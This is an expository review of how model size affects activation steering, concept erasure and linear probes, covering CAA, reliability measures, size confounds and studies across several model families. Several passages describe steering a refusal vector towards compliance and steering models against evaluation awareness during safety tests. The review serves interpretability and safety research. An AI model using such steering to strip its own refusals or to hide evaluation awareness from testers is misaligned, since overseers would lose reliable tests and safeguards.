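# How model size affects the reliability of activation steering, concept erasure and linear probes

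## Steering vectors, concept erasure, linear probes and how their reliability is measured

Activation steering, concept erasure and linear probing are techniques for controlling or inspecting a large language model through its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model writes, erasure removes a direction, and a linear probe reads one to predict something about the input or the answer. All three need little compute and leave the model's weights unchanged. Researchers mostly develop them on open models small enough to run on one or two graphics cards, so anyone who wants to use them on a large model needs to check whether they work as well there.

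### The residual stream and model size

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

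Developers usually state a model's size as its parameter count, the number of weights that training sets. Steering and probing also depend on the number of layers and the width, which is how many numbers the residual stream holds for each token. Models with similar parameter counts can differ in both. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists Llama 2 7B Chat with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and Qwen2.5 7B with 28 layers and a width of 3,584. Larger models in a family generally have more layers and a wider stream, so a comparison across sizes changes both. Researchers match layers between models by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.44.

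### How the three tools work

The steering method that recurs throughout this literature is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each question comes in two copies. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. At a chosen layer $l$ they record the residual stream at that final letter, subtract one copy from the other, and average over all $N$ questions:

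$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,l} - h^{-}_{i,l}\right)$$

The two copies differ in a single token, so most of what is peculiar to the question cancels. While the model generates text, CAA adds the vector back at the same layer:

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v_l$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value steers the model away from the behaviour. Papers differ in where they add the vector, which could matter. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. In both setups, a prompt the model would have refused anyway therefore gets the same push as one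 it would have answered.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, $w \cdot h + b$, and predicts "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. There are two common ways to find the weights. The difference-of-means probe sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. For paired data, this difference equals the CAA vector. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. This can give less weight to directions in which the examples vary for unrelated reasons.

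The simplest form of concept erasure removes the component of an activation $h$ along a unit vector $u$: $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. A concept is often encoded along more than one direction, so practical methods remove several directions, or compute in closed form the whole subspace that linear classifiers can use and remove that.

### A small example

Suppose the residual stream were two numbers wide. One question pair gives the activations (4, 5) with the behaviour and (0, 2) without it, a difference of (4, 3). Another pair gives (3, 6) and (1, 1), a difference of (2, 5). The steering vector is the average of these differences, $v = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

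The same direction serves as a probe, which scores each activation by its dot product with $u$. A natural threshold is 4, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

| Activation | Behaviour | Probe score | After erasing $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | present | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| (3, 6) | present | 6.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| (0, 2) | absent | 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| (1, 1) | absent | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
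| (2, 2) | new input | 2.8 | (0.32, −0.24) |

The new activation (2, 2) scores 2.8, so the probe predicts that the behaviour is absent. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds (1.5, 2) and gives (3.5, 4), which scores 5.3, so the probe now predicts that the behaviour is present. Erasure sets every score to zero. In this toy case, it also moves the two positive activations to the same points as the two negative ones, so no classifier of any kind could tell them apart. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the two classes never overlap this exactly.

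### Reading a direction and acting on it

The steered activation had to score higher, because adding $\alpha v$ raises the score by $\alpha$ times the length of $v$, here 2.5. This would happen even if the later layers ignored the change. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Whether steering along the direction causes a change in behaviour depends on the rest of the network, and needs separate evidence.

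Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured how far the two come apart. They built a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how widely examples of the same class spread, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ discounts the noisy directions heavily, and a very large one gives back the plain difference of means. They tried the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The best probes ranked a true answer above a false one, or a positive review above a negative one, 96 to 98% of the time. With the plain difference of means that fell to between 60 and 89%. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means. For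 truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did, at an equal cost in side effects. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar split between classification and steering when it studied conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering with the direction that best separated the classes brought the paper's behavioural score to only 0.156 and also produced refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of four separately trained probes brought the score to 0.530, although that average separated the classes less well. So even if probes improve with model size, steering may not.

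### Measures of reliability

Tan and colleagues measure steering by how it changes the model's propensity to show a behaviour, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't. They record the propensity at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the average propensity is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5.

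A straight line only roughly describes how the effect of steering changes with its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve and also finds one in practice. The probability of the target concept barely changes at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, counted only the change specific to the target concept and saw it rise, peak and fall, because strong steering ruins the output. The slope of a fitted line therefore depends partly on which strengths the experimenter tried.

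An average slope can also hide inputs that moved the wrong way. Two inputs with slopes of 3 and −1 have an average slope of 1, which suggests that the steering vector works, even though it moved the second input in the wrong direction. Such inputs are called anti-steerable. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the average effect and the share of anti-steerable inputs separately. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that share was about a third. The variance across inputs, which measures how far the individual slopes spread around their average, is a related measure.

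The usable range is the set of strengths that change the behaviour without making the model incoherent or incapable. Panickssery and colleagues found it by trial, keeping to smaller multipliers because larger ones degraded the text. Raj tried several strengths and chose the one with the largest behavioural gain whose loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then kept that strength fixed and repeated both measurements on fresh data. Only 37.5% of the choices passed again at the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points, which suggests that a strength can look safe on the data used to select it and fail elsewhere. Coherence needs a separate check. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one setting had a respectable-looking raw score of 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

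Side effects are changes in anything other than the target behaviour. Raj's budgets use benchmark accuracy, which measures lost capability. Sadeghi and Becker use a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over neutral sentences. This divergence is zero when steering leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they differ more. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at the same divergence, so that no direction looks more effective just because it disturbs the model more. They note, however, that directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on a particular task.

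Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can make a probe look more reliable than it is. In the worked example, every positive outscores every negative, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose that a different style of prompt raises all four scores by 3. The AUROC is still 1, but the negatives now score 4.6 and 4.4, above the threshold of 4, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Tests on shifted data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training examples, should therefore also report accuracy at the original threshold. The counterpart for steering is Tan and colleagues' relative steerability, which divides the steerability of a vector carried over from another prompt setting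 by that of a vector extracted in the new setting.

High probe scores can also come from shortcuts. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict properties of words, such as the last letter. They also built predictors that were given only surface facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it, and counted only the probe's accuracy above the best of these. This removed much of the apparent signal found with a cruder baseline.

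### What a fair comparison across sizes holds constant

Wu and colleagues show that comparisons of steering across model sizes can easily mislead. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris or Einstein. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, a default set-up gave an effect that grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This set-up used the same raw strength and the same hand-picked relative depth in every model, and measured the effect from the first token only. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. When they scaled strengths to each model and selected layers and strengths on separate concepts, the effect changed by +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, which is consistent with either no trend or a moderate rise. They estimate that ruling out a slope of about +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

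Steering strength is the most obvious of these confounds. The length of the residual stream vector differs greatly between models and between layers, so the same value of $\alpha$ can have a slight effect in one case and overwhelm the activation in another. In the worked example, the added vector had a length of 2.5 and the activation (2, 2) had a length of 2.8, so the added vector was 88% as long as the activation. For an activation ten times as long, it would have been 9%. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to strengths of 5 to 25, while a Qwen model of nearly the same size needed 100 to 250. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) also reports that compressing a Qwen model's weights to 4 bits raised the typical activation length at one layer from about 50 to about 430, so a strength of 60 did roughly what 7 does in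 the uncompressed model. Large models often run in compressed form to save memory, so raw strengths are especially misleading when comparing them with small models.

A partial remedy is to express steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does for each token. Sadeghi and Becker scaled their strengths this way and still used values ten times smaller for Gemma, Google's open model, than for the other two models. Wu and colleagues also caution that equal fractions may not produce equally strong steering.

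Layer choice is harder to equalise because the best relative depth varies between models. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes for hallucination worked best at 9% depth in GPT-2 Small, 59% in GPT-2 XL, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that using the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6 points (on a scale of 100) in GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two small older models. Wu and colleagues steered at two-thirds depth and found that between 25 and 88% of concepts passed their tests, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by size. When they selected the layer and strength on separate data, the chosen depth was about 80% in every Qwen3 model they tested up to 14 billion parameters, and the pass rates rose to between 71 and 100%.

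Comparing models by their best layers introduces a different bias. Each layer's measured score is its true score plus noise from a finite test set, so the highest score is likely to be inflated by noise. This bias grows with the number of layers. If the noise were normally distributed and independent across layers, and all layers were equally good, the best score would exceed the true score by about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise with 32 layers and about 2.4 with 80. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7 billion parameters and 80 at 70 billion, so the larger model would score higher on average even if the two were equally good.

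It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which shrinks the effect. Acharya and colleagues measured it for logistic regression probes in 16 models and found that choosing the peak layer after the fact inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. The inflation did not tend to grow with depth, but they tried 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models had no more chances to score well by luck. Steering sweeps over every layer are probably more affected, especially on small test sets. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, compared layers on 50 questions per behaviour. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another removes the problem.

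Model family and training recipe also have to stay fixed. Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data, so no difference between their results can be attributed to size. Trends pooled across several families have a similar problem. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to detect whether a model distinguishes being tested from ordinary use, and reported that this ability grew smoothly with size across four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined two families separately and found no such trend in either. Comparing sizes within one family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each size is trained separately and may also differ in data and recipe.

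The best choice of probe also depends on the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared two probe designs on a 32-billion-parameter model and predicted that the simpler one, which reads only the last token, would perform better only with fewer than about 9,300 labelled examples. Two experimenters with different amounts of labelled data could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about which probe suits a large model.

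There are three competing views on how model size affects reliability once these choices are controlled for. The first is that steering weakens as models grow. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports this pattern for CAA at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The second is that larger models can be steered at least as well as small ones if the strength and layer suit the model. The third is that the concept, the data used to make the vector or probe, and the model family explain more of the difference in reliability than size does.

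## The case that steering weakens in larger models

Steering could weaken with size in two ways. A vector of a given strength might change behaviour less in a larger model, in which case the user could compensate by increasing the strength. Or the range of usable strengths might shrink until any vector strong enough to change the model's behaviour also makes it incoherent. The second problem would be serious for safety testing, because researchers use steering to make models treat a test as ordinary use, and they most need to test the most capable models. The evidence for a smaller effect comes mainly from Llama 2, and the evidence for a shrinking range comes from a small experiment on Gemma 3.

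### Refusal steering in Llama 2

According to Wu and colleagues, the only systematic study of CAA across model sizes is *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, which Ali, Xu and colleagues posted in July 2025. Ali and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question paired a harmful request, such as one for help stealing money, with an answer that refuses and an answer that complies. They built a refusal vector at every layer with the usual CAA method. They then steered one layer at a time, adding or subtracting that layer's vector, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed from its unsteered value on the test questions.

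The peak effect fell as the models grew, even though picking the best of many noisy layers inflates the peak more in deeper models. The peak came at a relative depth of about 0.4. The best layers for adding and for subtracting the vector were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model. At all three sizes, subtracting the vector (steering towards compliance) had the larger effect.

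### The fitted curve

Ali and colleagues summarised the decline with an exponential curve, where $x$ is the size in billions of parameters and $y$ is the peak effect:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

| Size | Exponential term | Peak effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 70B | practically zero | 0.08 |

The effect is about 21 percentage points at 7B parameters, 9 at 13B and 8 at 70B, so nearly all of the drop comes between 7B and 13B. The curve is flat beyond about 20B. Taken literally, it implies that a 700B model would be just as steerable as the 70B one.

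There is little reason to take the formula literally, though, because it has three free parameters and the study has only three model sizes. Such a curve can pass exactly through any three points that fall quickly and then level off. The exponential term is negligible at 70 billion parameters, so the constant 0.081 is the 70B result. Subtracting it from the other two values leaves 0.127 and 0.010, a ratio of about 12.4 across a gap of 6 billion parameters, which gives a decay rate of ln(12.4)/6 = 0.42. The multiplier 2.4 is then set so that the curve passes through the 7B result. The study has no fourth point to test the curve's shape, and the power law $y = 0.081 + 350\,x^{-4.07}$ passes through the same three values just as well.

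The curve's fitted parameters are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the 13B effect had been one percentage point higher, the decay rate would have been 0.31 and the multiplier 1.1. If the study used 50 test questions, as the original CAA work did, one completely reversed answer would move the average by two points, which is more than the difference between the 13B and 70B models. The curve also exceeds 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, which is impossible for a change in probability.

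With this set-up, steering changed refusal less at 13 and 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but the measurements do not establish a scaling law.

### Ceilings and steering strength

The choice of behaviour could explain part of the decline. Panickssery and colleagues had already steered refusal in the 13B model. Without steering, the model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78, so steering could raise it by at most 22 points. Adding the vector raised the probability to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. The 8-point rise is close to the 9 points on the fitted curve, but the 22-point fall is far from it, so the curve may describe upward steering only.

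Such a ceiling can make a constant steering effect appear to weaken as models grow. A rise in probability from 0.78 to 0.86 is a shift of about 0.55 on the logit scale. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.5 by 13 points but a probability of 0.9 by only 4. If the larger Llama 2 chat models refuse more often without steering, the measured effect would fall even if the vector shifted the logits equally at every size. Comparing logits, as Tan and colleagues do, would largely avoid this problem.

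Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that subtracting the vector worked better because safety training had already pushed the chat models towards maximum refusal, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. This is probably not the full explanation, because the fall from 0.78 to 0.56 is a logit shift of about 1.0, nearly twice the upward shift, although averages over many questions convert to logits only roughly.

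Refusal is also an unusual behaviour to generalise from. In the 13B results of Panickssery and colleagues, adding the vector raised survival instinct by 28 points, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) by 26 and hallucination by 24. Subtracting it lowered them by only 7, 12 and 12. A peak effect of 9 points is therefore a poor guide to how strongly CAA can steer a model of this size. Adding the vector also usually has a larger effect than subtracting it, the reverse of the pattern for refusal. Ali and colleagues warn that other topics might give different results.

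The other doubt is that the same nominal strength may have changed the larger models' activations proportionally less, because Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector by the average length of the activation differences in their dataset, not by the length of the residual stream. In Qwen3, Wu and colleagues found that the raw vector's length varied between 12 and 27% of the residual stream's, with no consistent relation to model size. They point out that uncorrected strengths can create an apparent decline just as easily as an apparent rise.

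In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models with CAA at strengths from −10 to 10 and averaged the results over a set of personality, political and safety-related traits. In the 8B model, the share of answers showing the target behaviour rose up to a strength of about 2 and then fell. In the 70B model, it kept rising up to about 6. The peak was equally high in both models, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the 8B one.

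A threefold stretch means that a strength of 1 in the 70B model has roughly the same effect as a strength of one third in the 8B model. Where the effect is about proportional to strength, a strength of 1 would therefore move the larger model about a third as far. In Llama 2, the effect fell by a factor of 2.6 between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A stretch of similar size would account for that entire decline without any loss in the best achievable effect, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two generations of models differ.

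### The shrinking usable range in Gemma 3

The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of usable steering strengths could narrow from both ends as models grow, until none is left. If steering is too weak, the model recovers and answers as it would have anyway, which the post says Llama 3.3 70B can do, and if it is too strong, the model loses capability.

The ratio between the highest and lowest working strengths is a better measure than the size of the effect at a fixed strength, because the ratio has no units. If a larger model's residual stream vectors are twice as long, both limits should roughly double and the ratio should stay the same. Hao and colleagues' results for Llama 3 look like this kind of rescaling.

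Claude, Anthropic's model, ran the experiment for the post. It took the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl", made a second copy with "hawk" in place of "owl", and subtracted the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl". It then steered Gemma 3 models of different sizes with this vector at a range of strengths while asking them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). For each strength, it counted the responses containing the word "owl" and scored the steered model on five simple Python problems. The usable range was the set of strengths at which the model gave the wrong answer but could still write code.

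In the smaller models, a range of steering strengths produced the answer "owl" while the text stayed coherent. The larger models became incoherent before they began to answer "owl", so no strength worked. The author then tried two more questions on the three smallest models, one about geography with a Sydney/Canberra vector and one about planets with a Venus/Mercury vector. The range of working strengths again narrowed with size, even for the planet question, which was the easiest of the three to steer.

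The measurements are coarse. Five coding problems can't locate the upper limit precisely, and counting the word "owl" doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from rambling that includes it. The first vector contrasts two wrong answers, so it steers towards owls and away from hawks, but not directly away from "falcon". The other two vectors avoid this flaw because each includes the correct answer.

A bigger problem is that factual knowledge probably varies between the models. The caracara is an obscure bird, so a small model may assign similar probabilities to several answers, and a slight push could be enough to change which one it gives. A larger model that assigns "falcon" a high probability needs a much stronger push. The experiment could then be measuring knowledge as much as steerability.

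The false answer was meant to imitate steering against evaluation awareness, which also aims to make a model treat something false as true. But the author concedes that a clear, well-known fact may be harder to override than a hazy inference about whether a conversation is a test. Steering also worked worse than expected overall, which the author attributes mostly to the difficulty of inserting one specific false fact, and possibly to inexperience with steering. The author still found the difference between model sizes worrying.

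Most replies to the post concerned its method, which commenters criticized as the simplest form of steering. They recommended testing more layers and more varied questions. One suggested that larger models arrange their activations in more complicated shapes, so that moving them in a straight line by adding a vector takes them outside the region the model can use. Another had developed a method that trains the intervention by gradient descent. This commenter reported no clear size limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but had not yet tried larger ones. The author agreed that better methods might help, but pointed out that a safety plan would then depend on someone inventing them as fast as models grow.

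Other work partly supports the commenters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces a way of training steering vectors that did better than two earlier training objectives at all four Gemma sizes tested, so one method's failure at a given size doesn't show that steering can't work at that size. But using a single pair of sentences may not be why steering was weaker in the larger models. When *What's the plan?* (2026) steered rhymes in Gemma 3, extra training pairs mostly helped with the less capable models, and the most capable ones could be steered with a few pairs or even one. Hao and colleagues likewise found that single-pair vectors worked better in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model.

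The choice of target probably matters more. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found large differences between types of behaviour. Three factual questions are weak evidence of how any of those behaviours would respond in a larger model.

### Evidence from other models

The best recent support for the view that steering weakens in larger models comes from OLMo 2, an open model family. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions because earlier evidence on size was contradictory. They steered both models towards unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy, using four methods of finding the vector and ten strengths. The models wrote answers of up to 256 tokens, longer than most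 steering studies allow. Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The final score was the harmonic mean of that rating and scores for coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it was low if any one of the three was low.

The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the 32B model did in 2. The other 6 were inconclusive. This is stronger evidence than a test of one behaviour with one vector, and it covers free text instead of multiple-choice answers. But the comparison pools results from the same ten steering strengths for both models. If the 32B model responds best to a different range, as the 70B model did in Llama 3, it would score worse on average even if its best setting were just as good. Deshpande and colleagues also caution that they tested only two sizes of one model family.

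*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) also suggests that steering weakens in larger models. It used activation addition to bring Gemma 2's performance in other languages closer to its performance in English. On a multilingual test of common sense, the smaller models improved more, and stable transfer was harder to achieve in the larger ones. The reported comparisons again use the same steering strength for every model size.

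The audit by Wu and colleagues corrected for steering strength and found no significant trend in Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters, but its results look less favourable for models above that size. The table gives the average effect of steering towards a concept, measured as a change in log-probability relative to a control concept.

| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
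| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

The steering effect is smaller in the larger model in three of the four families. This doesn't establish that steering weakens with size, because Wu and colleagues searched fewer layers and strengths in the larger models, so they were more likely to miss the best setting there. They conclude only that steering had a significant effect at every size. Compression is unlikely to explain the gap, because Qwen3 32B showed an effect of 4.9 with 8-bit compression and 4.3 without it.

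Some recent results show no weakening. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that shortens the output of reasoning models by suppressing passages of doubt. With the strength tuned for each model, it saved 30 to 35% of tokens at 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, though the two larger models use only about 3 and 22 billion parameters per token. An ordinary difference-of-means direction, computed separately for each model, saved 26.7% at 8 billion and 25.9% at 30 billion. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 2 models towards analogies raised a combined quality score by 0.53 to 0.80 points, with the largest gain in the 27B model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds more steerable concepts in the larger Pythia models.

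### Why larger models might be harder to steer

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector is still part of the sum at the last layer. Its influence can fade because later layers add enough to make it a small share of the total, or add something that cancels it.

Panickssery and colleagues note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially from layer to layer. If it grows by 4% per layer and a steering vector is added at a relative depth of 0.4, the vector's share of the stream falls to about 47% of its initial value over the remaining 19 layers of Llama 2 7B, and to about 15% over the remaining 48 layers of Llama 2 70B. The 4% figure is illustrative, and the difference could disappear if the stream grows more slowly per layer in deeper models.

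Experiments on single models show that steering effects can fade before reaching the output. When *Stories in Space* (2026) steered one layer with the weights of a linear probe, other probes detected the change at that layer, but it vanished within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers did change the output. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found similar fading in a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually refining a whole passage. After steering at layer 6, the probe readings had almost returned to normal by the final blocks, except when the steering was extreme. Neither result shows that the fading gets worse with model size.

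The Llama 2 results fit the dilution hypothesis poorly. At a relative depth of 0.4, the 7B, 13B and 70B models have about 19, 24 and 48 layers left. The 5 extra layers between 7B and 13B came with a drop of 12 percentage points, while the 24 extra layers between 13B and 70B came with a drop of 1. If the number of remaining layers were the main cause, most of the drop should have come between 13B and 70B. Dilution also doesn't explain the OLMo 2 result well, because Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer, so the vector was added again at each one.

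The forum post favours a different explanation for Gemma 3. Larger models may recall facts through more powerful, redundant circuits spread over more layers, so if a steering vector disrupts one circuit, others can still produce the right answer. This would make well-known facts hard to override without making tone, personality or refusal any harder to steer. One test would be to steer models of different sizes on facts they all know equally well, and then on a behaviour that doesn't depend on recall. The experiment in the post used neither control.

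## The case that larger models can be steered at least as well

No study has repeated the Llama 2 experiment and found the opposite. The case that larger models can be steered at least as well comes from studies that steer towards facts, topics and personas, often with vectors that CAA would not produce. One proposes a reason why larger models might be easier to steer, another claims that they are, and others compare steering with telling the model what to do.

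### Alignment with the output

The proposed reason comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, where Jayadev Billa tries to predict which concepts steering vectors can influence. He starts from the logit lens. A model normally produces logits only after its last layer, by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to a middle layer, which is possible because the stream has the same width at every layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers left the stream unchanged.

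Billa then counts how often that early prediction is right. For $N$ prompts, each with a single correct next token $t_i$, the linear accuracy of layer $l$ is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the top-ranked token is the correct one and 0 if it isn't. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a layer scores only if "France" outranks every other token. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens to choose from, so guessing would score practically nothing. The measure also needs no training, unlike a linear probe.

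The link to steering is a short piece of algebra. Write $C(h)$ for the logits that the output matrix gives to an activation $h$, and $d$ for the steering vector. If the normalisation is roughly linear, then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so steering adds the vector's own logits to those the model already had. In the toy example of the first section, the steering vector was (3, 4). It would add 7 to the logit of a token with output weights (1, 1), and nothing to that of a token with weights (4, −3). A vector can separate two groups of activations perfectly and still point at no useful token.

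Billa found cases like this in Gemma 2 2B. Steering worked with the vector for solid versus liquid, which ranked its target token first in the vocabulary. It did almost nothing with the vector for odd versus even numbers, which ranked its target below 13,000th.

The algebra ignores the layers between the steered one and the output, which may amplify, cancel or transform the vector. It should therefore hold best near the end of the network, and measurements support this. On five tasks, including arithmetic and geography, $A_{\text{lin}}$ in Gemma 2 2B was zero through the first 16 of its 26 layers and rose steeply from about layer 18. Steering at the middle layer had practically no effect on any of the tasks. Adding a vector from London to Paris at the middle layer did not change the completions, but adding it at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Yet a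 logistic regression probe classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. An experimenter who always steers at the middle layer could easily conclude that facts like these can't be steered, when the problem is the choice of layer.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 concept pairs, such as Europe/Asia and metal/wood, with about 88 prompts for each side. He used the difference of means as the steering vector, added it to prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target token's probability rose. A concept's peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicted its largest rise in probability, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

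Concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero partly inflate that correlation, because steering doesn't move them. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The highest value comes from Qwen 1.5B, the smallest of the five, and is based on ten concepts, which makes it hard to accept Billa's description of this as a difference between smaller and larger models.

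### The Pythia models

Billa also ran the test on five sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. Only 23 of the 25 pairs could be used with Pythia, because its tokenizer splits the target words of the other two into several tokens.

| Pythia size | Mean peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Concepts above 0.1 | Mean rise in probability | Correlation |
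|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

The third column counts the concepts, out of 23, whose peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ is above 0.1. The count grows from 5 to 9 and then levels off after 2.8B. Billa calls these concepts steerable, but $A_{\text{lin}}$ is only a predictor of steerability, and the column includes a concept whether or not steering moved it.

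The measured effect, in the fourth column, supports a weaker conclusion. It grew 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly all of that growth came between 160M and 410M. The effect was 0.038 at 410M and 0.037 at 6.9B, with lower values in between. Without the smallest model, there would be no upward or downward trend.

The correlation in the last column rises from 0.42 to 0.86, which means that the predictor, $A_{\text{lin}}$, sorts steerable from unsteerable concepts better in the larger models. This could happen without any change in the strength of steering.

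The growth in $A_{\text{lin}}$ probably also has a simple cause. In Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. Larger models answer more of the prompts correctly, so more concepts would clear the threshold even if nothing else about their activations changed. Better knowledge would then make steering easier, whereas in the Gemma 3 owl experiment it may have made steering harder. Both could be true, because a vector can only push towards an answer that the model has some representation of, and the push can fail when the model strongly favours another answer.

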